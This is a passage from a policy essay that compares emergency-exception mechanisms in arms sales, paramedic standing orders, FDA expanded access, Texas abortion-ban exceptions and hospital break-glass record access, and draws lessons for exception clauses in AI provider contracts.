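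The State Department's Office of Inspector General found in its *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) that most of the arms had not arrived when it examined the sales in late 2019. The department had quickly approved the 14 transfers that needed only its own authorisation. The other eight were sales between governments. By November, the Pentagon had issued formal offers for six of them, and the buyers had signed three and rejected one. Some deliveries would not begin until 2020 or later.

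A 30-day wait would therefore have made little difference to most of these deliveries. Officials had also first proposed in April that Iran be the reason for an emergency. If the department had formally notified Congress on 30 April, the waiting period would have ended a week after Pompeo's certification. The waiver saved little time, but it avoided a month in which Congress could have acted before the sales went ahead.

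The inspector general concluded that Pompeo had followed the law, but did not judge whether there had been an emergency, because the law does not define the term and gives the executive wide discretion. Review after the fact is a weak check if the reviewer has no standard to apply. The inspector general also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians from the precision-guided bombs or taken steps to reduce it. The department denied that the law required it to do so. Members of Congress had been asking about that risk for months, so an emergency was a poor reason not to assess it fully.

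Congress could lose control even without an emergency. From January 2017 the department approved 4,221 transfers to the same two countries, worth $11.2 billion, that were each too small to require notice. Some included parts for the kind of precision-guided bombs that members were holding up in larger sales. An AI usage limit that applies only above a certain size would have the same weakness unless it counted related uses together.

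Later administrations have also used the emergency power. Secretary of State Antony Blinken invoked it twice in December 2023 to supply Israel with tank and artillery shells. The Stimson Center's *Emergency declaration for arms transfers to Israel* doubted that the waivers were necessary, partly because the normal review for Israel takes only 15 days. Still, the case for a waiver is stronger for shells that an army can fire within weeks than for bombs that arrive the following year.

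The United States issued more waivers after it and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 6 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio waived review of a sale to Israel worth nearly $660 million, and waivers for Gulf states followed two weeks later. Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane* objected that manufacturers had often not yet built the weapons. On 1 May Rubio approved another $8.6 billion in arms sales to Israel, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026) notes that the announcements all described the emergency in similar language. By then a ceasefire had held for more than three weeks, according to The Express Tribune's *US bypasses Congress for $8.6b arms sales to ME allies* (2026).

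ARY News' *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* reports that the largest item was $4.01 billion to replenish Qatar's Patriot air defences. Iran had struck Gulf states that host American bases, so Qatar plausibly needed interceptors in case the ceasefire failed. An early contract can also secure an earlier place in the manufacturer's queue, even if delivery is years away, but that argument would justify skipping review of almost any weapon in short supply.

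The law would be harder to use for non-emergencies if a certification had to state when the weapons would arrive and why waiting 15 or 30 days would make them too late. Congress could then withdraw the waiver for any weapons that did not arrive by the stated date. An emergency exception for AI could similarly require the user to record how soon they had to act and why they could not wait for approval, so that a reviewer can check whether asking first was impossible.

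### Swiss ammunition for Ukraine

Switzerland had the opposite problem in 2022, when Germany asked for an exception so it could give Ukraine about 12,400 Swiss-made rounds for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank useful against drones. Germany had promised when it bought the ammunition not to pass it on without Swiss consent. The Swiss government refused that spring and again in November. Swiss law forbids arms exports to a country at war with another, and the government held that neutrality required it to treat Russia and Ukraine alike.

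Germany already had the rounds, and Switzerland could not have physically stopped it from sending them to Ukraine. The limit was purely contractual, like Anthropic's, yet Germany kept its promise during a war in which Ukraine badly needed air defence. This weakens the argument that customers will ignore a contractual limit when the need is great enough. A government has strong reasons to comply if it expects to buy from the same supplier again and wants other countries to keep similar promises to it.

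Swiss law left officials no room to agree, even though the Gepard is a defensive weapon, so a faster answer would not have helped. The government had proposed a power to depart from its export rules in exceptional circumstances, but parliament rejected this in 2021, a few months before Russia invaded Ukraine. Many members feared that ministers would use the power to approve lucrative sales. The American experience with undefined emergencies suggests that they had reason to worry, but they could have written a narrow exception, such as one for air defence ammunition going to a country under invasion.

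In February 2023 Germany ordered new Gepard ammunition from another supplier, the arms company Rheinmetall, which set up a production line in Germany and delivered the first rounds that autumn. Swiss arms makers worried that foreign buyers would avoid them in future. In December 2025, more than three and a half years after Germany's first request, the Swiss parliament voted to relax the re-export rules for a group of mostly Western countries. Opponents announced that they would seek a referendum.

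## Paramedics and experimental drugs: standing orders and telephone approval

Ambulance services have long used both permission in advance and live approval, and researchers have compared the two since the late 1980s. Under live medical direction, a crew radios or telephones a hospital and asks a doctor, or sometimes a specially trained nurse, for orders. Under standing orders, the doctor in charge of the service writes protocols beforehand and the crew follows them without calling anyone. Standing orders are in effect a standing exception to the principle that paramedics treat patients on a doctor's instructions.

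American crews gradually moved toward standing orders. HMP Global Learning Network's *40 Years and Counting Part 3* calls the older system "ask-then-do" and says that looser protocols could work only with tight quality review. In 1996 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration warned that long conversations with doctors were delaying patients' arrival at hospital, HMP Global Learning Network reports. In 2002 Bryan Bledsoe, an emergency doctor and former paramedic, called for "aggressive, medically sound standing orders" instead of real-time control.

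### How much time a call takes

Erder, Davidson and Cheney (1989), in *On-line medical command in theory and practice*, compared patients whose crews called a doctor with patients whose crews did not. Pointer, Osur and colleagues (1991), in *The Impact of Standing Orders on Medication and Skill Selection*, compared three six-week periods in Alameda County, California, with different amounts of live direction. Gratton, Bethke and colleagues (1991), in *Effect of standing orders on paramedic scene time for trauma patients*, and Rottman et al. (1997), in *Online Medical Control Versus Protocol-Based Prehospital Care*, compared patients treated before and after crews received standing orders. *Standing Orders for Field Intravenous Lines Do Not Shorten Prehospital Time* (1992) had the best design. For a year, whether crews in a busy urban service needed a doctor's order to put a drip into an injured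 patient depended on whether the date was odd or even.

| Study | Patients | Extra time at the scene with live direction |
|---|---|---|
| Erder and colleagues | Patients receiving advanced care | 8 minutes |
| Pointer and colleagues | Patients in three six-week periods | 5 minutes |
| Gratton and colleagues | 197 unstable trauma patients | Almost none (15.3 minutes against 15.1) |
| *Standing Orders for Field Intravenous Lines Do Not Shorten Prehospital Time* | 521 trauma patients | None (10.6 minutes against 11.4) |
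| Rottman et al. | 581 patients with chest pain, shortness of breath or altered consciousness | 1 minute |

The two largest figures come from weaker comparisons. Crews may have called more often about patients who needed more treatment, which would explain some of the eight minutes, and Pointer and colleagues acknowledged several possible flaws in their method. Gratton and colleagues had a 92 percent chance of detecting a two-minute difference if one existed. So a call probably adds little time for injured patients, perhaps because one paramedic can talk while another works. The service that alternated days nevertheless kept standing orders permanently, because they did no harm and made radio reports shorter and more focused.

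The call takes several minutes, though it does not always delay the ambulance. Wuerz, Swope and colleagues (1995), in *On-line Medical Direction*, had observers time the calls in 245 cases at a university hospital. The calls averaged about four minutes, roughly a third of the time the crew had for treatment. Rai, Tennyson and Marshall (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Physician Medical Control Calls*, found an average of three minutes in recordings from 2016.

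Crews spend little of this time getting through to a doctor. In the simulated ambulance journeys of *Feasibility and acceptability of pediatric expert teleconsultation during critical ambulance transports*, most crews who called a doctor connected on the first attempt within 30 seconds. A well-staffed line can make t(reach) very short, but describing the case and deciding what to do still take minutes. Even people who do this every day take, on average, at least twice the 90 seconds in Michael's missile example.

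Video has not clearly made consultation faster. *Video support for prehospital stroke consultation* describes a simulation in which video added about six minutes at the scene, though only a few crews took part and none had used video before. *A pilot study on feasibility and hypothesis exploration* describes a small randomised trial in which remote consultation cut the time at the scene from about 37 minutes to 20. But the consultation in that trial was meant to gather the patient's history early, so it replaced work the crew would otherwise have done at the scene.

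### How often the doctor changes the treatment

Crews in Erder and colleagues' study had little choice about whether to call a doctor, and doctors departed from the written protocol in only 3.7 percent of calls. *Comparison of Interventions in Prehospital Care by Standing Orders* (1994) examined 1,008 cases from an urban service in the north-eastern United States that already had standing orders. Doctors gave orders in 14 percent of these cases. Of their 171 orders, 59 repeated what the standing orders required or allowed, and 21 were for further doses of heart drugs during a cardiac arrest.

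However, in 61 of the 1,008 cases the doctor ordered something potentially useful that the standing orders did not cover or the crew had not done. The calls also introduced some mistakes. The error rate was 1.8 percent for the doctors and 0.6 percent for the paramedics, but the doctors may have dealt with the harder decisions, so the difference does not show that they had worse judgment.

Wuerz and colleagues found that doctors gave orders in 19 percent of cases, many of them for treatments that the standing orders already authorised. They concluded that live direction plays an important role in good care, but the fact that a doctor gave an order doesn't show that the patient was better off.

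There is little evidence on patient outcomes. Erder and colleagues reported improvement in 5.5 percent of patients with a call and 3.2 percent without one, but if calls made no difference, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. About 1 percent deteriorated in each group. In Alameda County, crews with standing orders gave fewer drugs and drips in less serious cases, and hospital outcomes did not measurably change. Rottman et al. found that inappropriate treatment decisions fell from 7.4 to 5.1 percent when paramedics switched to protocols, although the live direction that the protocols replaced came from nurses at a single hospital. All of these studies could have missed a small effect on survival.

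Los Angeles gave its crews standing protocols for seven common complaints and for major injuries. *Implementation of standing field treatment protocols in an urban EMS system* (Eckstein, 2001) covers the first 21 days, when crews used the protocols 2,177 times. Hospitals reported on 1,450 of these patients. Three had received the wrong treatment and two others had received an unnecessary drug, and none came to harm.

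The crews were much worse at keeping records. In 45 percent of cases they did not document reassessing the patient after each dose, and in 40 percent they did not attach a copy of the heart tracing. Anyone who replaces live approval with later review depends on such records, so an AI system should create the log automatically instead of leaving it to a busy user.

Doctors seem to contribute far more when crews choose which patients to call about. *Feasibility and utility of telemedical support through a paramedic-led primary response service* describes a German service whose paramedics consulted a remote doctor in 367 of 2,165 missions between 2019 and 2021. Paramedics reported whether the doctor had changed the planned treatment for 203 of these consultations, and the doctor had done so in 114, or 56 percent. The exact gap between this figure and the 3.7 percent in Erder and colleagues'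 study means little, because the studies differ in their patients and measures. Still, crews appear to know fairly well when they need help. Erder and colleagues suggested giving paramedics more discretion and reserving calls for selected cases.

### What still requires a call

Paramedics with standing orders now rarely call a doctor. The services that Rai and colleagues studied, which worked with a Massachusetts medical centre, sought a doctor's direction in less than 1 percent of their responses. The most common reason, in 32 percent of 519 calls, was a patient who refused treatment or transport. Crews then often have to determine whether the patient is capable of making that decision, which can't easily be settled by a protocol. Other calls concerned the level of care a patient needed during transfers between hospitals, or how to manage a ventilator. State rules also required a doctor's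 order before a crew stopped trying to revive someone under the protocol for ending resuscitation. Waiting a few minutes for that order does little harm compared with stopping wrongly, which is irreversible.

The doctors spent only 27 hours on the telephone during the year, and never took more than seven calls in a day. But the service needed someone available around the clock, and a fifth of the calls came between 1 and 8 a.m. For an AI provider, too, most of the cost of live approval would be keeping a competent person available for infrequent calls.

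Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Base Contact Requirements* (2025) requires crews to call the hospital before giving some treatments and "concurrently" with starting others. Crews may generally start cardioversion, an electric shock that resets an abnormal heart rhythm, while contacting the hospital, but they must call first if the patient's circulation is still adequate. They must also call before exceeding the maximum dose in a protocol or giving certain antidotes for an overdose.

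The county does not explain each choice, but the pattern makes sense because a patient with failing circulation can't wait. A patient who still has good circulation can wait, and has more to lose from an unnecessary shock. The same treatment can therefore require a call beforehand in one case and a call during treatment in another. An AI contract could similarly require the provider's consent for a use when there are hours to spare, and only notice at the time of use when there are minutes.

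Orange County EMS Agency's *9-1-1 Advanced Life Support Base Contact, Standing Order, Hospital Contact* (2026) requires crews to call about adults with unstable vital signs when no standing order applies, so live direction is a fallback for cases the drafters did not foresee. If the call is cut off, the crew may start or resume the appropriate standing order without calling again.

### When nobody answers

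The California Code of Regulations' *Medical Control* requires each local agency to write criteria for treatment when communications fail and for treatment before the crew has reached anyone who can approve it. Counties have adopted opposite defaults on whether crews must call for approval before treating.

The San Diego County Emergency Medical Services Office's *Communications Failure* (2025) lets a crew that cannot contact a hospital give treatments that normally need a doctor's order if the crew reasonably decides that delay may endanger the patient. The crew must keep trying to call, report verbally as soon as it gets through, and submit a form within 24 hours. It can't declare a communications failure because of routine radio traffic unless it has made reasonable attempts to contact more than one hospital.

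Yolo County Emergency Medical Services Agency's *Communication Failure* (2018) has the stricter default. When a crew cannot reach a doctor, it may follow its ordinary protocols but may not give treatments that require a doctor's order. This protects patients from a paramedic's mistaken use of a risky drug, but when a radio breaks, patients can miss a treatment that any doctor would have approved.

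The same problem arises when the line works but nobody is there to answer it. The County of San Luis Obispo's *Communication Failure* (2017) counts it as a communication failure when no doctor or qualified nurse is available to take the report or give orders. An AI contract that requires the provider's consent needs a similar definition, since a switchboard operator may answer at once even if nobody with authority to consent is available.

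Tuolumne County EMS's *Advanced Life Support without Base Hospital Contact Report Form* (1998) was for crews who treated a patient without a required order. The paramedic could tick that the equipment failed, that the hospital did not respond immediately, or that the patient's condition required treatment before the call. A hospital doctor then chose among five verdicts, one of which was that the treatment was appropriate "but could have been delayed" until radio contact or arrival. This let the doctor judge whether the treatment was right separately from whether the paramedic should have asked first.

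Crews may also skip a required call even when they could make it. In the simulated journeys with critically ill children, crews working as usual attempted the call in 17 of 36 journeys. Ten of the other 19 involved a cardiac arrest. Crews with a dedicated video system attempted the call in 34 of 36, so ease of use matters a great deal. But a rule gives little protection in the most urgent cases if people ignore it then, and people who do the right thing end up breaking it. It would be better to exempt such cases openly and require a report.

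### The FDA's emergency rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to balance similar risks in its expanded access programme, which lets doctors use unapproved drugs outside clinical trials. The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening condition with no comparable treatment, the potential benefit must justify the risk, and the use must not interfere with trials of the drug. Treatment can ordinarily begin 30 days after the FDA receives a new application, or sooner if the agency agrees. An ethics board (institutional review board) must also review the use, and the patient must consent.

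Four rules relax these safeguards, each to a different degree.

1. **One patient, by telephone (21 CFR 312.310).** If the patient needs treatment before anyone can submit an application, an FDA official can authorise it by telephone. There is a separate number for nights and weekends. According to the eCFR, the doctor or the drug's sponsor, usually its manufacturer, must explain how the use meets the criteria and agree to submit the paperwork within 15 working days.
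2. **No time for the ethics board (21 CFR 56.104).** The doctor can treat first and report to the board within five working days. This applies in a life-threatening situation with no standard acceptable treatment and too little time to get the board's approval, under the definition that Michigan State University reproduces. Any later use of the drug at the same institution needs the board's review, according to the eCFR's *Exemptions from IRB requirement*.
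3. **A patient who cannot consent (21 CFR 50.23).** The treating doctor and an independent doctor must both certify that the patient's life is in danger, that the patient cannot consent, that there is no time to get consent from a legal representative, and that no approved treatment is as likely to save the patient. If there is no time for the second opinion either, the treating doctor may proceed alone. An independent doctor must then review the decision in writing within five working days, as the University of Nevada, Reno's *FDA Regulations for the Protection of Human Research Participants* explains, and the board must receive the documents in the same period.
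4. **Emergency trials without consent (21 CFR 50.24).** Researchers may test a treatment on patients who cannot consent, such as people found unconscious after an injury, if an ethics board approves the trial beforehand. The researchers must first consult the communities from which the patients will come and publicly disclose the plan and its risks.

The rules postpone only the steps that cannot be done in time. Someone at the FDA must still approve a single emergency use before it starts, but the form can be submitted afterward. The board's review can also come later, because convening a committee takes longer than reaching an official on duty. A contract with an AI provider could likewise postpone the written justification and the legal review but still require the provider's quick approval first, provided the response window is long enough for a telephone call.

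The ethics-board exemption also stops applying once a need is foreseeable. A hospital that has used a drug once in an emergency has reason to expect another such patient, so it should ask the board before the next one arrives. Similarly, an AI contract could let a customer use an unlisted exception once, provided the customer reports it. The two sides would then have to decide whether to add the exception to the contract, and the customer could not keep using it as an unforeseen emergency.

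In trials, nearly all of the deliberation takes place before the emergency. Researchers cannot know who will have a heart attack next month, so they consult the community the patients will come from. The plan must also define, from scientific evidence, how long the treatment remains useful. Within that time, researchers must try to reach a legal representative and, if feasible, ask for consent. Otherwise, they must try to give a family member a chance to object. The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* also requires an independent committee to monitor the data, and researchers to tell patients or their families about the trial as early as feasible. *Research Without Consent* (2003) says the rules ended an almost four-year halt in resuscitation research, but that researchers had used the exception infrequently.

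### Speed and refusals

The Government Accountability Office examined nearly 5,800 expanded access requests from fiscal years 2012 to 2015. According to its report, *Investigational New Drugs* (2017), the FDA allowed 99 percent of them to proceed and typically answered emergency requests for single patients within hours. That is fast enough for many patients who need an experimental drug, but not for someone in cardiac arrest.

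If the FDA was right about every request, a refusal rate of 1 percent means that permitting all of them automatically would have done less harm than blocking them all, unless a wrong approval was at least 99 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. This doesn't show that the approval is unnecessary, because automatic permission would also change the requests. Doctors who know that they must explain a case to an official are less likely to submit a bad one, so the review may prevent many bad requests.

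The manufacturer also screens requests, usually first. In the Reagan-Udall Foundation's (2026) sequence, the doctor asks the company for the drug before the ethics board and the FDA consider the use. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Let It Grow* notes that emergency treatment may begin as soon as the FDA authorises it, but only if the company has agreed to supply the drug. GAO found that little was known about how many requests manufacturers refused, because those requests never reached the FDA. The 99 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often patients failed to get a drug.

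Manufacturers can also reintroduce a delay that the rules have removed. Some have insisted on an ethics board's approval letter before shipping a drug for emergency use. Boards that could not meet in time have instead sent a letter acknowledging the use, and manufacturers have accepted it. An AI customer can face the same delay if its contract with the provider allows an emergency use but a cloud company between them insists on approving it too.

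### Doctors, drug companies and AI providers

The ambulance studies make live approval look better than it would be between an AI provider and its customer. A doctor on call wants the patient to survive and generally loses nothing by agreeing to a sensible treatment. The doctor also works in the same field as the paramedic and knows more about it. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about Claude but much less about air defence, and it might fear bad publicity or object to the operation itself.

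A drug company is a closer comparison to an AI provider because it controls a product that the patient needs, and its interests can differ from the patient's. Some manufacturers told GAO they worried that a bad reaction in a desperately ill patient would lead the FDA to suspend testing of the drug, which could delay its development. This worry could influence whether they supply it. An AI provider might similarly refuse a justified use because a public failure would hurt the company more than refusing to help in an emergency would.

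But an outsider with different interests can be valuable. Unlike an experimental drug, which puts most of the danger on the patient who takes it, an autonomous weapon mainly endangers people other than its user. A provider that shared its customer's aims would be a poor safeguard for those people.

Los Angeles crews used their standing orders more than 2,000 times in three weeks, so supervisors could quickly find out which instructions paramedics misunderstood. Hypersonic missile attacks are too rare to reveal such misunderstandings, so the Pentagon and a provider would have to test the wording of a military exception in exercises.

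## Medical exceptions in abortion bans: how wording works under pressure

American states that ban abortion generally let a doctor perform one to save the pregnant woman's life. This exception is a standing carveout, because the doctor can apply it without asking anyone. This section considers whether doctors can use such exceptions as their drafters intended, not whether states should ban abortion. Texas has an unusually full record of how its exception has worked in practice, including two rulings by its highest court, several studies of patients and a legislative rewrite.

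In September 2021, Texas banned most abortions after detection of a fetal heartbeat under SB 8, a law that private citizens enforce through lawsuits. The Human Life Protection Act followed in August 2022, with criminal penalties. Its exception allows a doctor to perform an abortion if, "in the exercise of reasonable medical judgment", the woman has a life-threatening condition caused or worsened by the pregnancy. The condition must also put her at risk of death, or at serious risk of substantial damage to a major bodily function, unless she has the abortion.

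### The choices in the wording

"Reasonable medical judgment" is an objective test, based on what a prudent doctor who knew the case could have concluded. A good-faith test depends only on what the treating doctor sincerely believed. Doctors who challenged the law wanted a good-faith test because they feared another doctor's later opinion would expose them to liability, according to State Court Report's *Texas Supreme Court Rejects Call to Clarify Exception to Abortion Ban*. In *State of Texas v. Zurawski* (2024), the Supreme Court of Texas kept the objective test but held that the state must prove that no reasonable doctor would have reached the same conclusion. It added that a good-faith test would protect doctors less, since prosecutors could use a doctor's views on abortion as evidence of bad faith.

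That argument has some force, and it would apply to a provider that distrusts a commander's motives. But much of the protection comes from the burden of proof, which the wording of the exception did not mention. A doctor reading it in 2022 could not have known how much disagreement the court would allow.

A drafter can also choose between an exception and a defence. If an exception applies, the doctor has not broken the law. An affirmative defence requires the doctor to prove a justification in court, and even a doctor who expects to win may not want to risk a trial. In 2023 Texas gave doctors who treat certain pregnancy complications an affirmative defence to civil claims, and two years later it replaced the defence with an exception. A break-glass procedure for AI works more like a defence, because the user must justify the override afterward.

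The wording on how close the danger must be matters most when a patient can deteriorate quickly. Amanda Zurawski was 17 weeks pregnant when her doctors told her a miscarriage was inevitable. Her membranes had ruptured, but the fetus still had a heartbeat, so they refused to perform an abortion and sent her home. Three days later she developed septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A rule that requires imminent danger would make a doctor wait until most of the time to respond had passed.

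The court confirmed that the Texas exception never required the danger to be imminent. Because all pregnancies carry risks, it also rejected a trial judge's broader wording, which would have covered any complication that made a pregnancy "unsafe". An exception can therefore require severe danger without requiring that it be immediate. Under similar wording in an AI contract, a utility that found malware capable of shutting down its power grid could use a model against it without waiting for the shutdown to begin.

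The penalty affects how certain a doctor needs to be before acting. A doctor who violates the Texas ban can face life in prison, a civil penalty of at least $100,000 and the loss of their medical licence. Suppose a doctor handles 50 pregnancy emergencies over a career, with a 1 percent chance each time that a prosecutor will challenge the decision. The chance of at least one challenge is about 40 percent. A doctor may therefore refuse treatment that is almost certainly legal, much as a bank may refuse a lawful payment for fear of sanctions. An AI customer normally risks much less for breaching a contract, but a military officer who expects a court martial might behave like the doctor.

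### How lawyers came to approve treatment

The Texas exception leaves the decision to the treating doctor, but doctors often turned to hospital lawyers first. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that in the summer of 2021 lawyers for two Dallas hospitals, Parkland and Clements, told doctors to offer an abortion only if they could document severe infection or bleeding. The lawyers had no court ruling or state guidance to rely on. Doctors across the state ordered laboratory tests, hoping for signs of infection that would let them act.

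Hospitals also required second opinions. Damla Karsan, a Houston obstetrician, testified about a patient who was bleeding heavily at 15 weeks of pregnancy and whose fetus had a fatal condition. Karsan thought the patient should be offered an abortion, but the hospital required two doctors to agree and a specialist did not. The specialist may have been right, but the Supreme Court of Texas noted that hospital policy, not the legal standard, had determined Karsan's decision.

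The Dallas hospitals relaxed their policy after their own doctors collected evidence of harm. Lawyers helped write language that doctors could put in a patient's chart to justify an abortion after an early rupture of the membranes. At Parkland a second doctor still had to agree, and at Clements the chief executive also had to approve, which doctors said could cause delays at weekends. UT Southwestern, the medical centre that runs Clements, denied that its protocols delayed care.

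An exception that had given permission in advance now required live approval from the hospital. The prepared wording for patient charts was the better part of the new policy, because it settled most of the legal question for one diagnosis before the next patient arrived. A military lawyer could do the same for AI by deciding in advance which kinds of attack fit an exception.

In Houston, five hospital groups that handle about 80 percent of the region's births and pregnancy-loss hospitalisations either advised doctors to wait or left the decision to them without promising legal support. Most doctors there told ProPublica that their hospitals had told them about these policies only orally. One patient, Brooklyn Leonard, visited three hospitals over five days after her waters broke at 14 weeks. At a hospital owned by the company HCA, her doctor wrote that no intervention was legal while the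 fetus had a heartbeat. Karsan then treated her at another HCA hospital.

Ohio is another example besides Texas. A researcher who studied obstetricians there says in *When Lawmakers Make Medical Decisions, Patients and Providers Suffer* that institutions often interpreted abortion laws "even more conservatively than they are written".

### Evidence from patients

The main studies concern women whose membranes rupture before the fetus can survive outside the womb. Waiting gives a small chance of a surviving baby but allows time for infection. *Maternal Morbidity and Fetal Outcomes Among Pregnant Women at 22 Weeks’ Gestation* (Nambiar, Patel and colleagues, 2023, first published in 2022) provided the evidence that changed the Dallas policy. It followed 28 women, 26 of them with this condition, at Parkland and Clements over eight months. *Maternal Morbidity following Periviable Prelabor Rupture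 of Membranes after Texas Senate Bill 8* (Ghafir, Fahl and colleagues) compared patients at three Houston hospitals before and after the 2021 law. ProPublica analysed billing records from hospitals across Texas for women who lost a pregnancy in the second trimester.

| Study | Patients | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nambiar and colleagues | 28 women in Dallas | Women elsewhere who ended the pregnancy immediately | Serious complications in 57 percent, against 33 percent |
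| Ghafir and colleagues | 161 women in Houston | Before and after the 2021 law | Sepsis rose from 9.4 to 29.2 percent |
| ProPublica | About 2,200 hospital stays a year | Nine quarters before and after the law | Sepsis rose from 2.9 to 4.5 percent |

The Dallas study shows that waiting was dangerous, but it cannot isolate the law's effect. It had so few patients that each one changes the result by almost four percentage points. The comparison group came from other states, and some of the Dallas women might have chosen to wait anyway. In Houston, about half of patients chose an immediate abortion before the law changed.

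The Houston study is stronger because it compares patients at the same hospitals. After the law took effect, doctors offered an abortion only once a patient had an infection or serious bleeding. Among women who waited, the median time from rupture to delivery rose from 3 days to 6.5, and the sepsis rate rose from 15 to 30 percent. After adjustment, the overall risk of sepsis roughly tripled, but the study was not randomised, and the data are compatible with a risk anywhere from 1.4 to 6.2 times as high.

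Five newborns survived to leave hospital after the law, and one did before it. People who disagree about abortion will weigh that result differently. But the Supreme Court of Texas held that doctors could legally offer an abortion for this condition without waiting for infection, so the delays went beyond what the law required.

ProPublica's statewide figures cover far more patients but in much less detail. They come from billing records, which don't show why a doctor waited, and hospitals may have changed how they recorded sepsis. Sepsis rose from 3.7 to 6.9 percent among women with no record on admission that the fetus's heartbeat had stopped. It also rose from 2.1 to 3.1 percent among women whose fetus had already died, although the ban did not apply to them. The second increase suggests that something besides the legal restriction contributed, such as changes in record-keeping or excessive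 caution by doctors.

The regional comparison is more useful for judging the effect of hospital policy because both regions had the same law. The sepsis rate rose 63 percent around Houston but 29 percent around Dallas and Fort Worth, where more hospitals supported early treatment. The regions' patients and hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the doctors' accounts that hospital policies made a difference.

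### Asking a court in advance

In December 2023 Kate Cox was about 20 weeks pregnant with a fetus that had trisomy 18, a serious chromosomal disorder. She, her husband and Karsan asked a court to authorise an abortion before Karsan performed it. On 7 December a trial judge issued an order protecting them, according to *In re State of Texas* (2023), the Center for Reproductive Rights' brief for Cox.

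The attorney general, Ken Paxton, wrote to three Houston hospitals that the order "will not insulate you" from liability. In its *Relators emergency motion for temporary relief* (2023), the state argued that Karsan's good-faith belief did not meet the law's objective test. The Supreme Court of Texas agreed in *In re State of Texas* on 11 December and directed the trial judge to withdraw the order. Karsan had not stated that, in her reasonable medical judgment, Cox had the kind of life-threatening condition the exception required. By the time of the ruling, Cox had left Texas to seek care.

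The court said that a woman who qualifies for the exception does not need a court order, because the decision belongs to doctors. It also said that a doctor in a true emergency need not wait to consult colleagues. The ruling confirmed that the exception was standing permission, but it left Karsan without the advance protection she had sought. The court suggested that the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, could publish guidance on hypothetical cases and "identify red lines".

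Paxton's letter illustrates another danger of live approval, which is that someone else can still punish the user for relying on it. An AI contract should therefore name the people who can approve an exception and state that their approval binds the provider, even if its own lawyers later disagree.

### Was the law clear?

Texas argued in *Zurawski* that its law already allowed doctors to treat life-threatening conditions. Its expert witness, an obstetrician, acknowledged that confusion had led to "suboptimal care", but said "The law is quite clear" and blamed a lack of guidance. The court largely agreed with the state's reading of the exception, and said a doctor who tells a woman that her life is in danger but that the law forbids the abortion she needs is "simply wrong". In the court's view, the law did not require Zurawski to wait until she was sick enough.

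Some evidence supports the state's position. The text did not require imminent danger, and doctors at Baylor Scott & White, a large hospital group in the Dallas region, said the group's leaders had always supported treating these patients. By the time of ProPublica's 2025 investigation, Paxton had threatened hospitals but had not sued one over an abortion.

But the court found no earlier case interpreting Texas's historical exception for saving a woman's life, so lawyers had little to guide them in 2021. Two justices who joined the *Zurawski* decision wrote separately that the doctors' confusion or their request for clarity was understandable. One of them, Justice Busby, also complained that the Medical Board's proposed rule merely restated the statutes. The Texas Legislature's analysis of the 2025 bill recorded the sponsor's view that differing provisions had "resulted in ambiguity".

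The state was therefore mostly right about what the exception allowed, but its officials could have made that clear much sooner. Many Houston hospitals kept their policies even after the court had explained the law, so unclear wording was not the whole problem. Judy Levison, a doctor at Baylor College of Medicine, said her department chair had told her that supporting these abortions could cost the hospital tens of millions of dollars in state funding. ProPublica found no reports that Texas had withdrawn funding from a hospital for this reason, but hospitals might still fear losing it.

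### The 2025 clarification

The Texas Legislature passed the *Life of the Mother Act* with only four votes against it, and the law took effect on 20 June 2025. It states that a doctor can act before a danger is imminent or has harmed the woman, and defines "life-threatening" as "capable of causing death or potentially fatal". It also replaces the 2023 affirmative defence with an exception and requires courts to follow the *Zurawski* ruling on the state's burden of proof.

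An earlier version of the bill removed the requirement that a condition be life-threatening. The committee restored it, according to Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group quoted by Live Action News. The final law clarified when doctors could act but kept the exception narrow.

The act also says that doctors and lawyers who discuss whether the exception applies are not aiding or abetting an illegal abortion. This makes consultation safer, but hospitals can still require it. More usefully, the act required free legal training for lawyers and a course for doctors who provide obstetric care. Training the lawyers makes sense because their advice had often determined whether doctors felt able to act.

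Governor Greg Abbott said the law would give doctors "legal security and clinical clarity" (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Signs Life Of The Mother Act In Austin*, 2025). The patient studies cannot test that claim because their data end in 2023. ProPublica asked the Houston hospital groups whether they would change their policies if the bill passed, but they did not answer. The act left the ban's criminal and civil penalties in place, so a hospital that mainly feared punishment may still want its lawyers to approve treatment first.

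## Break-glass access to hospital records

Hospitals usually let a doctor open a blocked patient record in an emergency without anyone's approval. Their software limits most employees to patients they are treating, but it can't know that a doctor has just taken charge of someone who arrived unconscious. A break-glass procedure, named after the glass people break to reach a fire alarm, lets the doctor override the block. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes a justification, an automatic log and later review as its standard safeguards. A typical override works like this:

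1. The doctor looks up the patient, and the system refuses to open the record.
2. The doctor declares an emergency and gives a reason.
3. The record opens at once, often for a limited time.
4. The system logs who opened the record, when and why.
5. A reviewer later checks whether the doctor needed it, and the hospital can discipline a doctor who did not.

In the United States, 45 CFR 164.312 requires healthcare organisations to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency and a way to record and examine activity on their systems. The rule does not require an override button or set the share of emergency accesses that organisations must check.

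### Optimistic access control

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, set out the general idea for computer security. Most systems are "pessimistic", meaning they block everything an administrator has not authorised. Povey objected that their designers rarely consider the risk of refusing access. In one example, someone has changed the printer's settings, and an employee with a deadline cannot find the administrator. An "optimistic" system would let the employee fix the printer and let the administrator judge the decision later.

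Povey's override applies only to questionable actions, which a user does not normally have permission to take but may have a good reason for. Dangerous actions stay blocked. Povey assumes that users are generally trustworthy, that they rarely need the override, and that an administrator can repair the damage. To make repair possible, the system must keep a log that nobody can alter and have a way to reverse each permitted action.

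Povey thought this approach might suit health care because the work is collaborative and urgent, but considered it a poor choice for financial systems because of the risk of fraud. Health care only partly meets the last assumption, though. An administrator can restore a record that someone has changed but can't undo the loss of privacy when a curious colleague reads a diagnosis.

### How often staff use the override

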